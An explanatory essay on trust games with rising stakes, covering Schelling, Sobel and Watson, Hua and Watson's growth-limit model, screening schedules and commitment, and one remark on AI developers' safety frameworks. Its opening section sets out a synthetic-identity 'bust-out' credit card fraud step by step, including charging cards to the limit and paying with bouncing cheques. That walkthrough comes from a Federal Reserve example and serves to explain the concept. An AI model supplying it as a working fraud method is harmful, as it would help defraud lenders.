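# Starting small: building trust by raising stakes, and defection when the stakes peak

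## Trust games in which the stakes can change

When one party cannot tell whether the other deserves trust, they can build it by starting with little at stake and raising the stakes as long as both keep their promises. Economists study this with trust games, models in which one player decides how much to risk on a second player, who then either honours the trust or betrays it. Small first steps limit the loss from an early betrayal, and they may expose an opportunist while the damage is slight. But expecting larger stakes soon gives an opportunist a reason to behave well until then.

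Consumer credit shows both effects. Fraudsters sometimes build a "synthetic identity", an invented borrower attached to a real Social Security number. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* on the subject, a lender typically rejects the first application because the borrower has no credit history, but some lender later grants a card or loan with a low limit. Timely payments over months or years then bring higher limits. An honest newcomer builds credit in much the same way.

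In a hypothetical example from the Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*, a woman opens seven credit cards in a false name, most with limits of about $5,000. She pays on time for four years, and most of the limits grow to around $35,000. Then, within two weeks, she charges every card to its limit, pays off the balances with cheques she knows will bounce, and charges the cards again before they do. She takes about $70,000 per account and never makes another payment.

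If she had defaulted in the first month, the low first limit would have kept the lenders' loss to about $5,000 a card, or twice that with the same cheque trick. Four years of good conduct raised the possible loss sevenfold. Other fraudsters take the money at once and never make a payment, but the Federal Reserve considers the patient method potentially more lucrative. The pattern is common enough that the Federal Reserve (2019) called synthetic identity fraud "fast-growing but little-understood" in a press release.

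### Where the idea comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling made the case for small steps in a 1950s essay on bargaining that became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory. Schelling imagined two parties who are each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep their own million, and because both can see this, they may never agree. If they split the million into many small gifts, each can test the other while risking only one small gift, because either can stop when the other fails to pay.

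Schelling argued that such bargains hold when the future dealings that cheating would destroy are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. The Red Cross scheme is weak at its end because no gift follows the last one, so nothing deters cheating on it. A party who foresees this has less reason to make the second-to-last gift.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, added hidden motives. One person must decide whether to trust another who may not wish them well and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises one of Sobel's models, in which one player chooses the size of a loan and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. In equilibrium (a set of plans that neither player can gain by changing alone), the loans grow gradually. Sobel also worked out when a player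 benefits from exploiting a good reputation, as the woman with seven cards did.

In the 1990s the economist Joel Watson ran a research programme on starting small. In a grant summary, Watson gave the example of treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries usually agree to these in phases, beginning with a few issues, because a country that carried out one huge, quick agreement while the other cheated would face disaster. They hope that a partner with nothing to gain from lasting cooperation will cheat early, when cheating does little harm. Watson developed the theory in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), where each partner doubts the other.

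People may start small because they doubt a partner's ability rather than its honesty. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a less developed country to find out whether it can complete a large project. The timing of the stakes matters much more when the doubt concerns honesty, because a dishonest supplier, unlike an incapable one, can choose to wait for a bigger order before it defects.

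The safety commitments of AI developers raise the same problem of timing. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on what it will do when its models reach given capabilities. The framework requires little while the models are weak and more as they improve, so the developer builds its early record of kept promises when they are easy to keep.

### The game, period by period

Hua and Watson use a version in which only one side can betray, which keeps the arithmetic short. In each period the trusting side picks the stakes, α, a number between 0 (no dealings) and 1 (the largest relationship open to the two). The trusted side observes α and makes its choice:

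- If it cooperates, both sides earn αΔ and play goes on to the next period. Δ is the flow payoff, the amount that each side earns per period of cooperation at full stakes.
- If it betrays, it gains αx, the trusting side loses αc, and the relationship ends. Here x is the betrayal gain and c the betrayal loss, both per unit of stakes.

Δ also stands for the length of a period, so that a period twice as long earns twice as much.

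With Δ = 1, x = 12 and c = 10, cooperation at full stakes gives each side 1 in the current period. If the trusted side betrays, it gets 12 and the trusting side loses 10. At α = 0.1 these figures are 0.1, 1.2 and 1, so the temptation to betray shrinks in proportion to the damage. If a card's limit eventually rises to $35,000, a limit of $5,000 corresponds to stakes of about 0.14.

Two simplifying assumptions are that betrayal is immediately visible and indisputable, and that the only penalty for it is the end of the relationship. A missed card payment nearly meets the first assumption, but cheating on an arms treaty may stay hidden for years. The second fits a fictitious borrower better than a real one, whom a bank can sue.

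### Discounting and the line between good and bad types

Both sides prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received next period. If δ is 0.9, a unit is worth 0.9 today if it is due next period, 0.81 if it is due in two periods, and about 0.35 if it is due in ten. Hua and Watson write δ as e^(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate and Δ is the length of a period. With Δ = 1, a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.105.

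Let V be the value of cooperating for ever at full stakes. Cooperation pays Δ now and leaves the same prospect in place next period, which is worth δV today. So

V = Δ + δV, which gives V = Δ/(1 − δ).

With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.9, V is 10.

Now compare this with betrayal. A partner who cooperates for n periods and then betrays gets

(1 − δⁿ)V + δⁿx,

a weighted average of V and x. If x is larger than V, the average falls short of x for every n above zero, and the best moment to betray is immediately. If x is smaller than V, every date of betrayal is worse than none. At constant full stakes, then, cooperation lasts only if

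x ≤ Δ/(1 − δ).

A partner is a good type if x, the payoff from betraying, is no more than the value of cooperating for ever, and a bad type if x is higher. In the example, cooperating for ever is worth 10. A partner with x = 8 therefore earns more by cooperating for ever than by betraying. A partner with x = 12 earns 12 by betraying now, but only 11.8 by cooperating once and betraying in the next period (1 + 0.9 × 12).

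The partner with x = 8 is called "good" because of its incentives, not its character. It would also gain from cheating in a single dealing, which yields 8 rather than 1, and it cooperates only because it values future dealings. If it expected full stakes today and stakes of 0.1 in every later dealing, cooperation would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. That is less than the 8 from cheating, so the good type would betray too.

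Lowering the stakes to a new constant level does not change the threshold, because α multiplies both sides of the comparison. The threshold rises sharply with patience. With Δ = 1, it is 5 when the discount factor δ is 0.8 and 20 when δ is 0.95. The length of a period has little effect if the discount rate r stays the same. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 10.51 for periods of length 1 and 10.05 for periods of length 0.1, and it approaches 1/r = 10 as the periods shrink.

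If the trusting side knew x, the best equilibrium for both sides with a good type would have full stakes from the first period. With a bad type there would be no trust at all, because any path of stakes has a period at or near its highest level, and in that period a bad type gains more by betraying than it could from continued cooperation. The trusting side foresees the betrayal and offers nothing in that period. Another period then has the highest stakes, and the same argument applies to it.

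### Hidden types and what a kept promise reveals

Only the trusted side knows its own x. The trusting side knows how common the various types are, and it revises its estimate as it watches what the partner does. Suppose that one partner in five is good, with x = 8, and the other four are bad, with x = 12. Good types cooperate. Let p be the probability that the partner is good before the period begins, and q the probability that a bad type would cooperate in it. After the trusting side sees cooperation, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the new probability that the partner is good:

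p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If half of the bad types would have betrayed, q is 0.5 and the posterior is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If all of them would have, the posterior is 1. If none would have, it stays at 0.2 no matter how many such periods pass.

A clean record is therefore evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy partner would have spoiled it. In the credit card example, four years of payments ruled out people who spend and disappear and people who cannot keep up with their bills, but not a borrower who was waiting for higher limits, since that borrower would also have made every payment.

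Hua and Watson let bad types differ in how much they gain from betrayal, and prove that those with larger gains never betray later than those with smaller gains. As cooperation continues, the bad types who remain are therefore those with smaller gains. In their numerical example, about 38% of partners are good, and the bad partners' gains are spread evenly between about 11.5 and 30. Once everyone with a gain above 20 has betrayed and left, good types make up about 58% of those who remain.

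### Why an all-or-nothing choice can rule out trust

Suppose the trusting side can choose only α = 0 or α = 1, and keep the earlier numbers: one partner in five is good, V is 10 and c is 10. If the trusting side offers full stakes, every bad type betrays at once, for the reason already given. Good types stay for ever. The expected value of the offer is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6,

so the trusting side refuses to deal. In general it needs pV to be at least (1 − p)c, which means that p must be at least c/(c + V). Here the requirement is one half. With a betrayal loss of 40 it would be 80%. Hua and Watson state the general point without figures: given only these two levels, no equilibrium with trust exists if good types are rare enough.

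Delay does not help, because betrayal earns nothing at zero stakes. A bad type therefore loses nothing by waiting, and the trusting side learns nothing by watching. Good types also lose, since each could have had a relationship worth 10 to both sides.

Keeping the stakes small is not enough to make a profit either. If they stay at 0.1 forever, every term in the calculation shrinks to a tenth and the expected value is −0.6, still a loss. Any profit has to come from raising the stakes after bad types have left.

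Suppose the trusting side plans stakes of 0.1 in the first period and full stakes from the second. If the bad types betrayed in the first period, the trusting side would lose 1 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, it would have a good partner and gain 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. The expected value of trusting would therefore be 1.02, so trust would be worthwhile even though four in five partners are bad.

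Bad types have no reason to betray early. A partner with x = 12 gets only 1.2 by betraying in the first period, but 0.1 + 0.9 × 12, or 10.9, by cooperating once and then betraying at full stakes. So all the bad types cooperate in the first period, and the trusting side learns nothing from it. If the trusting side carries out its plan, it can expect 0.1 − 0.9 × 6, or −5.3, which is almost no better than starting at full stakes.

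The problem is the tenfold jump. Hua and Watson prove that if the trusting side can choose intermediate stakes, an equilibrium with trust exists however rare the good types are, as long as there are some. In that equilibrium, the stakes must at some point rise slowly enough to tempt a bad type to betray early. How slowly depends on the growth limit, which is the rate of increase above which a bad type prefers to wait.

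## When an untrustworthy partner prefers to wait

Suppose that the stakes are α in the current period and will be α′ in the next. A partner that betrays now gets αx. If it cooperates once and then betrays, it gets αΔ now and α′x a period later, and the later sum is worth δα′x today. Waiting is the better choice when

αΔ + δα′x > αx.

Subtracting αΔ from both sides and dividing by δαx gives

α′/α > (x − Δ)/(δx).

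The right-hand side is the partner's growth limit. If the stakes grow by exactly this factor, the partner is indifferent between betraying now and betraying in the next period. If the stakes grow more slowly, the partner does better to betray now.

In their numerical examples, Hua and Watson set Δ = 1 and r = 0.1. That makes δ about 0.905 and puts the line between good and bad types at x = 10.51. A partner with x = 15 then has a growth limit of 14/(0.905 × 15), or about 1.031, which is 3.1% growth a period. The table gives the limits for five bad types and how long the stakes would take to rise from 0.1 to 1 at each rate.

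| Betrayal gain x | Growth limit per period | Periods for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 0.9% | 255 |
| 12 | 1.3% | 177 |
| 15 | 3.1% | 74 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 47 |
| 30 | 6.8% | 35 |

These rates are low. If a period is a year, a partner with x = 30 discounts the future at about 10% a year and still prefers to wait whenever it expects the stakes to grow by 7%.

The chance to betray is like an asset that its owner can sell only once. It pays αΔ in each period the owner keeps it, and its price, αx, rises with the stakes. The owner keeps it as long as the payment and the rise in price together make up for the delay. The payment is only about 3% of the price when x is 30, so most of the return has to come from growth, but it is almost 9% when x is 11.5, and then a little growth is enough. When periods are very short, the growth limit per unit of time simplifies to r − 1/x, the discount rate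 minus the payment as a share of the price.

Setting the growth limit equal to 1 gives x = Δ/(1 − δ), the same value that separated good types from bad types before. A good type's limit is below 1. For example, a partner with x = 8 has a limit of 0.967, so they would rather wait than betray even if the stakes were about to fall by 3%. As x grows, the limit approaches 1/δ, which is growth of 10.5% here, so even the greediest partner doesn't gain by betraying just before a larger rise.

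### Why a small trial before a jump screens out nobody

As the earlier example showed, a partner with x = 12 waits out a one-period trial at stakes of 0.1 if full stakes follow. The table shows the present value that three other bad types would get under the same plan by betraying in the first, second, third or fourth period.

| Period of betrayal | Stakes | x = 11.5 | x = 15 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
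| 1 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.51 | 13.67 | 27.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.42 | 13.29 | 25.57 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.34 | 12.94 | 24.05 |

All three do best in period 2, the first with full stakes, so the trial screens out none of them.

An untrustworthy partner's decision to wait depends on the ratio between the stakes in the trial and those that follow, so shrinking the trial only makes the jump larger. Enlarging it helps very little. A trial at half stakes is still followed by a doubling, far above the 10.5% increase that makes every type wait. For a one-period trial to make even the partner with x = 30 defect during it, the trusting side would have to risk almost the full stakes, about 0.94, and for the partner with x = 11.5 about 0.99.

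On a similar problem in international relations, Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes the argument that well-meaning states should always be able to find cooperative gestures that give up enough to be convincing but not so much that they are too risky to make. The trust game has no such middle ground when a single trial round is followed by full stakes, but adding rounds can create one.

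One way to use more rounds is to keep the trial at 0.1 and make it longer. To judge a wait of several periods, add up the gains and losses from each one. Staying on for one more period at stakes α, when the next stakes are α′, changes the partner's payoff by

αΔ + δα′x − αx,

discounted back to the start. The change is positive if the stakes are growing faster than the partner's limit, and negative if they are growing more slowly. During a flat trial every bad type loses a little in each period that it waits, and then gains a lot from the jump. If the trial lasts long enough, the accumulated losses are larger than the discounted value of the jump, and the bad type betrays at the start.

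At stakes of 0.1, the trial must last 27 periods to make the partner with x = 30 betray at once, 35 periods for x = 15, and 47 for x = 11.5. If each period is a year, a good partner would also have to spend several decades at a tenth of full stakes.

The sum also shows that looking only one period ahead can give the wrong prediction. In the first period of a 20-period trial, every bad type would do better by betraying now than by betraying next period. Yet all three of these partners wait, because they gain more from the jump in stakes in period 21 than they lose by waiting through the trial. Growth below the limit therefore leads a bad partner to betray only if no later rise is large enough to justify waiting.

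### The greediest betray first

The growth limit rises with x, so any growth that makes one bad type prefer to wait for the next period also makes all the less greedy types prefer to wait. This is the one-period case of Hua and Watson's result that greedier partners never betray later than less greedy ones. Their result holds for any schedule and any two dates.

The proof needs only the fact that each date of betrayal offers a payoff of the form A + Bx. Here A is the present value of all the cooperation payments received before that date, and B is the present value of the stakes on it. Take an early date with payoff A₁ + B₁x and a later one with payoff A₂ + B₂x. The partner prefers the later date when

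A₂ − A₁ > (B₁ − B₂)x.

The left-hand side is what the partner earns by cooperating in the meantime. It is positive (as long as the stakes are not zero throughout) and the same for every type. There are then two cases:

- If B₂ is at least as large as B₁, the stakes have grown fast enough to make up for the whole delay. The right-hand side is zero or negative, and everyone prefers the later date.
- If B₂ is smaller than B₁, the right-hand side is the loss from delay, and it grows in proportion to x. Partners below some cutoff prefer to wait, and partners above it prefer the early date.

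In both cases, whenever a partner is willing to wait for the later date, every less greedy partner strictly prefers to wait. So a greedier partner cannot stay longer than a less greedy one. Hua and Watson describe the greedier types as in effect less patient. All types have the same discount factor, but greedier types lose more from delay because they have more to collect.

Two of Hua and Watson's illustrations show how much the schedule matters. Both use the same mix of partners as before (38% good, with the bad types' gains between 11.5 and 30), and both have stakes that reach 1 in period 30. In one, the stakes grow by 0.9% a period, the growth limit of the least greedy bad type, so they start at about 0.77, and all bad types betray in the first period. In the other, the stakes start at about 0.15 and grow by 6.8% a period, the limit of the greediest type, and every bad type waits until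 period 30 to betray.

A rate in between splits the bad types into two groups. Suppose the stakes rise by 4% a period from 0.21, so they reach 1 after 40 rises. Partners with x above about 17 have limits higher than 4% and betray in the first period. They make up about 70% of the bad types, so one period of cooperation raises the probability that the partner is good from 38% to 68%. Nobody betrays for the next 39 periods, and the probability stays at 68%. Then the stakes peak, and the remaining bad types all betray in that period.

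By the time the stakes peak, the trusting side in this example has seen 40 promises kept, but it has learned nothing from the last 39. If it treated each of them as new evidence, it would be most confident just before the betrayal. Axelrod (1979) raises a similar worry in *The rational timing of surprise*, which takes the deceiver's side and examines when a government should use up a means of deception and when it should save it for a more important event. One implication is that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

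Bad types leave gradually only if growth in the stakes slows over time. Each then betrays when growth drops below its own limit, which is lower for partners with smaller x (6.8% for x = 30, 3.1% for x = 15). If growth speeds up instead, waiting becomes more attractive as time passes, so a bad type that does not betray in the first period waits until the peak or the period just before it.

### No bad type waits much beyond the peak

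Every bad type eventually betrays, because betraying at or near the highest stakes is worth more to it than cooperating forever. Given the order of betrayal, all of them have betrayed by the time the least greedy one does.

Bad types betray no later than the first period at the peak. The stakes stop growing at that point, and every bad type's growth limit is above zero, so each further period of waiting reduces its payoff. Some bad types may betray one period before the peak, if the final rise is smaller than their limit.

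Cooperation in the first period at the peak is therefore much stronger evidence of trustworthiness than cooperation in earlier years, but only if the partner also believes the stakes have stopped growing, because an untrustworthy partner decides when to betray based on the stakes it expects. If a bank regards $35,000 as the highest limit it will ever grant, but the borrower expects $50,000 next year, another year of payments is very weak evidence that the borrower is trustworthy.

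The argument also relies on a gap between good and bad types. Hua and Watson assume for most of their analysis that no partner's gain lies just above the dividing line. Without the gap, some bad types have growth limits very close to zero. A partner with x = 10.6, for example, would wait for growth of only 0.1% a period. If the stakes rise towards a ceiling ever more slowly, each bad type eventually betrays, but there may be no date by which all of them have. A partner just above the line gains very little from betrayal compared with cooperating for ever, but the trusting side still loses the full αc when betrayed.

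### When keeping faith is costly

In Hua and Watson's game, the partner benefits from cooperating in every period. This is realistic for an employee who plans to steal from the firm but draws a salary until then. Other opportunists have to spend money or effort to seem trustworthy. A con artist may repay loans with interest without having any use for the borrowed money, and a spy may have to do years of real work for an organisation he wants to damage.

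Let cooperation cost a bad type k per unit of stakes in each period, instead of earning it Δ. Waiting one period now gives −αk + δα′x, and this is more than αx when

α′/α > (1 + k/x)/δ.

This growth limit falls as x rises. At given stakes, every partner loses the same amount by keeping up appearances, but that loss matters less to a partner with more to gain at the end. So the order reverses, and the greediest type waits longest.

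The table below compares the growth limits when cooperating at full stakes gives the partner a payoff of 1, 0 or −1 per period, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Betrayal gain x | Cooperation earns 1 | Earns nothing | Costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −26% | 11% | 48% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% | 12% |

The partner with the negative limit is a good type and would wait even if the stakes were about to fall by a quarter. The partner with x = 10 is exactly on the dividing line between good and bad types. When cooperation brings a loss, all three partners are bad types, because none would cooperate forever at constant stakes. When cooperation earns nothing, all three have the same limit, so no schedule can give them a reason to leave at different times.

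The reversal holds between any two dates, for the same reason the original order did. The payoff from betraying on a given date still has the form A + Bx, but A now falls with each period of cooperation. A partner accepts the later date only if the growth in the discounted stakes, multiplied by x, makes up for the fall in A. So only partners whose x is above a cutoff prefer to wait.

Suppose the stakes start at 0.1 and grow by 15% a period, and good types gain from cooperation while bad types lose from it. Bad partners with x = 3 and x = 10 betray immediately, while one with x = 100 cooperates for about 17 periods and betrays at full stakes. A clean record still makes it more likely that the partner is good, because some bad ones have left. But the bad partners who remain are those with the most to gain from betrayal, rather than the least, as in the original game. The basic model gives c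 a single value, so it leaves out the possibility that partners who gain more also do more damage. If they do, the early stages fail to screen out the most harmful partners.

In general, the order in which partners leave depends on the ratio of a partner's payoff from one period of cooperation to its gain from betrayal. Partners with the lowest ratio leave first. In Hua and Watson's game, these are the greediest, because everyone earns the same Δ from cooperating. If everyone instead bears the same cost k, the ratio is negative and closest to zero for the greediest, so they leave last. If costs rose in proportion to the gain from betrayal, the ratio would be the same for all opportunists, and they would all betray at the same time. We therefore can't safely assume that early trouble will remove the worst partners without knowing what cooperation is worth to them.

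For the woman with seven credit cards, cooperation itself earned close to nothing. Most of her limits rose sevenfold in four years, which is 4.1% a month if the rise was steady. If paying on time neither earned nor cost her anything, waiting was worthwhile as long as she discounted the future by less than 4.1% a month, or about 63% a year. If the payments and the effort cost her 1% per month of what she could have taken at the time, the threshold falls to about 3.1% a month. In either case, only a fraudster who was very impatient or very worried about being caught early would take the money sooner.

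### What the condition assumes

The growth limit does not depend on the level of the stakes, because every payoff is proportional to them. In practice, the gain from betrayal may grow faster than the value of the relationship. Suppose that betraying at stakes α brings 15α² instead of 15α, while cooperation still pays α per period and the discount factor is again 0.905. At half stakes, betrayal brings 3.75 and cooperating for ever is worth 5.25. At full stakes, betrayal brings 15 and cooperating for ever is worth 10.51. The same partner is a good type at constant stakes below about 0.7 and a bad type above that level. Even a long trial at low stakes cannot expose this partner, because it prefers to cooperate at those stakes.

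The gain from betrayal may also grow more slowly than the relationship. If a new employee can copy the firm's whole customer list on the first day, larger responsibilities later add little to what a dishonest employee could gain by betraying the firm, so there is less reason to wait.

The model also assumes that the trusting side sees a betrayal at once. Suppose instead that it notices each betrayal with probability one half, and that the relationship continues otherwise. At constant full stakes, a single betrayal is then worth x plus half of the discounted value of carrying on. The dividing line between good and bad types falls from 10.51 to 5.75, so a partner with x = 8 now counts as bad rather than good. Waiting also becomes less attractive, since an early betrayal no longer rules out a later one. If the stakes are about to rise once and then stay level, the growth limit for x = 15 rises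 from 3.1% to 13%. Bad types therefore betray sooner, but half of their betrayals go unnoticed, so a partner who has never been caught may have betrayed several times.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) examines a harsher case, in which a firm can erase bad actions from its record. An opportunistic firm that has cheated its customers may look the same as an honest one. The main result is that if the firm is likely to stay in business long enough, its expected payoff is close to the lowest that customers could hold it to. This is true in every equilibrium, even when the firm is very patient and almost certainly honest. Honest firms end up with very long records, so customers have little confidence in a firm with a short record, and reputations build slowly.

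Finally, Hua and Watson assume that one betrayal ends the relationship. They call this a convenience and expect their results to survive without it. If only bad types betray, a betrayal identifies the partner as a bad type, and the trusting side sets the stakes to zero from then on. That reasoning fails where good types sometimes betray as well. In the repeated game of *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), a player can rebuild its reputation after abusing trust. Players who lose little by honouring trust and players who lose a lot by it both mix between honouring and abusing it for much of the game. The second type betrays for certain only when its reputation is close to the maximum. A single betrayal in that game therefore counts against the partner but does not prove which type it is.

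A dishonest partner may also be able to start again with somebody else, as a fraudster can under a new false name. This makes it less willing to wait, because each period with the current victim delays the fresh start. Suppose a fresh start is worth 1 and is available from the period after the betrayal. At stakes of 0.1, this raises the growth limit of a partner with x = 15 from 3.1% to 9.5%. At full stakes the limit rises only to 3.8%, because the value of the fresh start is then small compared with what the partner can take from the old relationship. A fixed fine for betrayal, by contrast, gives a dishonest partner another reason to wait, because it takes away most of the gain from a small betrayal but little of the gain from a large one.

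## Choosing a schedule of stakes in advance

A trusting side that knows how bad types respond to rising stakes can plan the increases accordingly. Suppose it can also bind itself to a full schedule, announced at the start, that it must follow until the partner betrays. A lender might do this by writing future credit limit increases into the contract. Binding matters because the best plan in advance may include a step that the trusting side would later prefer not to take.

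In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson studied how two partners who doubt each other choose a schedule of stakes. They set the stakes together, then each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. Watson looked for efficient equilibria, roughly those that no other equilibrium improves on for every type of both partners. In these equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

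### Why a low enough start always makes trust pay

The result about pessimism can be checked by hand in the one-sided game. In the earlier example, one partner in five is good, the others gain 12 by betraying, the trusting side loses 10 when betrayed, and cooperation yields 1 per period with a discount factor of 0.9. At full stakes, the trusting side breaks even only if at least half of its partners are good. So enough bad partners have to betray before the stakes reach that level to raise the share of good ones among those who remain from a fifth to a half.

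The trusting side can sustain this if the betrayals are spread out over time. Suppose that one partner in eleven betrays in a given period. Per unit of stakes, the trusting side loses 10 on that partner and earns 1 on each of the other ten, so it breaks even. The share of good types among the remaining partners rises by a factor of 1.1. After ten such periods, that share has risen from 20% to 52%, and moving to full stakes is profitable.

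Some bad types will betray while others wait only if they are indifferent between the two, so the stakes must grow at exactly the bad types' growth limit, here 1.85% a period. Stakes that reach their full level after ten periods therefore start at about 0.83. When good types are rarer, the climb is longer and starts lower. If only one partner in a hundred is good, it takes 42 periods and starts at about 0.46. The method works as long as there are some good types.

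It would not work if every bad type betrayed in the first period. A partner with x = 12 does that only if 12α, its gain at the opening stakes α, is worth at least as much as cooperating for ever. The trusting side earns the same cooperation payments as its partner, so a good partner cannot be worth more than 12α to it either. Its expected payoff is then at most

0.2 × 12α − 0.8 × 10α = −5.6α,

which is a loss at any opening level. In general, exposing everyone at once can pay only if pa is greater than (1 − p)c, where p is the share of good types and a is the smallest betrayal gain among the bad ones. A lower start makes the loss smaller but cannot turn it into a profit.

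### Three schedules for the same partners

Hua and Watson construct three equilibria for the population used earlier, with 38% good types and bad types' gains between 11.5 and 30. In one, every bad type waits through the early, low-stakes periods and betrays later, when the stakes are high. The early stakes are lower than they need to be, since in some periods the trusting side could raise them without tempting anyone to betray, and both sides would earn more. Hua and Watson compare this to a job market in which able workers get more education than they need to stand out from the rest.

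The other two equilibria have no such slack. In one, the stakes start at 0.77 and all bad types betray in period 1. In the other, the stakes start at 0.15 and all bad types wait to betray until the peak in period 30.

Adding up the trusting side's discounted payoffs gives the value of each plan:

- Immediate betrayal is worth 3.37 − 0.47c.
- Betrayal at the peak is worth 2.98 − 0.03c.

Immediate betrayal has the higher first term because the stakes start much higher, so the trusting side earns more from good partners. But the trusting side also takes its losses at once, at stakes of 0.77. With betrayal at the peak, the losses come at full stakes but 29 periods later, so each unit lost counts as only 0.055 today. Immediate betrayal is therefore better only if the betrayal loss c is below about 0.9. At c = 5, immediate betrayal is worth 1.0 and betrayal at the peak is worth 2.8.

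### Early exposure or betrayal at the peak

A footnote in Hua and Watson's paper gives a different rule. If c is larger than every bad type's x, the trusting side's favourite equilibrium is the one in which all the bad types betray in period 1. If c is smaller than every bad type's x, the trusting side prefers that they wait until the stakes peak. This rule does not hold for the payoffs in the paper's own game.

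To see why, take a bad type that is indifferent between betraying now, at stakes α, and betraying on some later date. Let D be the stakes on the later date, discounted to today, and M the discounted sum of the stakes in the periods before it. Waiting earns the partner ΔM from cooperation and then Dx from betrayal, so indifference means

αx = ΔM + Dx, or α − D = ΔM/x.

D is therefore smaller than α. The partner earns something while it waits, so it accepts a later prize that is worth less today. The trusting side's loss is proportional to the same stakes, so that loss is smaller too. Betrayal now gives the trusting side −αc, and later betrayal gives it ΔM − Dc. The advantage of later betrayal is

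ΔM + (α − D)c = ΔM(1 + c/x),

which is positive whatever c is. For example, a partner with x = 12 and a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between betraying at stakes of 0.5 and betraying one period later at 0.509. With c = 10, immediate betrayal costs the trusting side 5. Waiting earns it 0.5 and then costs it 4.58 in present value, a net loss of 4.08.

If there is only one bad type, this settles the question, because a schedule that grows at its limit leaves it equally willing to betray at the start or at the peak. With many types, only faster growth will make the greediest types wait, and for a given peak date, faster growth means a lower start and less income from good partners. This is why immediate betrayal was better in the two illustrations when c was very small. But the trusting side can also choose when the peak comes, and an earlier peak allows a higher start. The table gives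 the value of each plan for Hua and Watson's population at that plan's best peak date.

| Betrayal loss c | All betray in period 1 | All wait for the peak | Value, at the peak, of going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | never profitable | 4.0 | −2.1 |
| 40 | never profitable | 1.6 | −20.6 |

Waiting is better in every row, even when the trusting side loses nothing from betrayal, because bad types who wait keep cooperating. Hua and Watson also observe that when c = 0, the trusting side still starts small because it prefers that bad types not leave immediately. The footnote favors immediate betrayal at c = 40, which is above every bad type's gain, but no schedule with immediate betrayal is profitable there.

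The last column shows why the trusting side may need to bind itself. When c is 10 or 40, it expects to lose from the peak onwards, so if it were free to stop, it would do so just before the peak. Bad types would foresee this and betray sooner, and the plan would fail. In this population, a trusting side that cannot bind itself can let everyone wait for the peak only if c is below about 6.5. The illustration with immediate betrayal remains an equilibrium up to a c of about 7.1. Between those values, a high betrayal loss does leave early exposure available while ruling out late betrayal, because the trusting side would not go through with the last step. Its willingness to take that step depends on how common good types are, not on how c compares with x.

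The footnote's rule also doesn't always hold when the trusting side is free to stop. Suppose 90% of partners are good, the bad types' gains lie between 11.5 and 12, and c is 13. If all the bad types betray in period 1, the trusting side can get at most 8.16. If they all wait for a peak in period 11, it gets 9.12, and it never has a reason to stop because going on at the peak is worth about 8.2.

A comparison between c and x does appear if cooperation costs the bad type k per unit of stakes in each period, as in the con artist's case, while the trusting side still earns Δ. Indifference now requires

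αx = −kM + Dx, or D − α = kM/x.

The later prize has to be worth more today than the earlier one, to make up for the cost of keeping up appearances. The trusting side's loss therefore grows with the wait. The advantage of later betrayal becomes

ΔM − (D − α)c = M(Δ − kc/x),

which is positive only if c/x is less than Δ/k. If cooperation costs the bad type exactly as much as it earns the trusting side, k equals Δ and the condition is c < x, as in the footnote. Take x = 12 again, with k = Δ = 1. The partner is now indifferent between stakes of 0.5 today and 0.602 next period. Waiting earns the trusting side 0.5 and raises the present value of its loss from 0.5c to 0.542c, so it gains from the delay only if c is below 12. Hua and Watson say that their rule matches Watson's findings for a single bad type in continuous time. The rule needs payoffs like these, and in their own game every type profits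 from cooperation.

Both calculations also assume that the two sides discount the future at the same rate, but an employer may be more patient than its dishonest bookkeeper. Suppose a bad type with x = 30 earns 1 per period from cooperation and discounts as before, so that it is indifferent when the stakes grow by 6.8% per period. A trusting side that does not discount at all earns 1 from each period of delay, but its eventual loss grows by 0.068c, so it prefers early betrayal if c is above about 15. The case for late betrayal is therefore weakest when the loss is large and the trusting side gives future losses the same weight as present ones.

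### A slow start as the penalty for betrayal

Losing a relationship doesn't deter betrayal if the betrayer can quickly find an equally good partner who knows nothing about it. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, return to their 1996 model, in which strangers meet, stay together as long as both want to, and can always start again with someone else. In this model, a slow start can make cooperation possible even when nobody doubts anybody's type, because a betrayer has to go through another slow start with the next partner.

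Suppose that cooperation at stakes α pays each partner α per period, that cheating a cooperative partner brings an extra 2α, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If every relationship began at full stakes (α = 1), a cheater would gain 2 and lose nothing by moving to a new partner. To deter cheating, a new relationship has to be worse than an established one by at least 0.22 per period on average, because 0.22 in every future period is worth 2 today. Ghosh and Ray's formula for the quickest efficient path then gives two periods with no cooperation, a third at stakes of about 0.6, and full stakes from the fourth.

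Two people who have just met would both be better off skipping the slow start, as long as everyone else insists on it, because the prospect of starting slowly with someone new would still deter them from cheating. But if every new pair skips the slow start, that deterrent disappears. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the poor early payoffs as a "bond" for entering a relationship, and finds that new partners are similarly tempted to waive it. The temptation disappears if they are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future.

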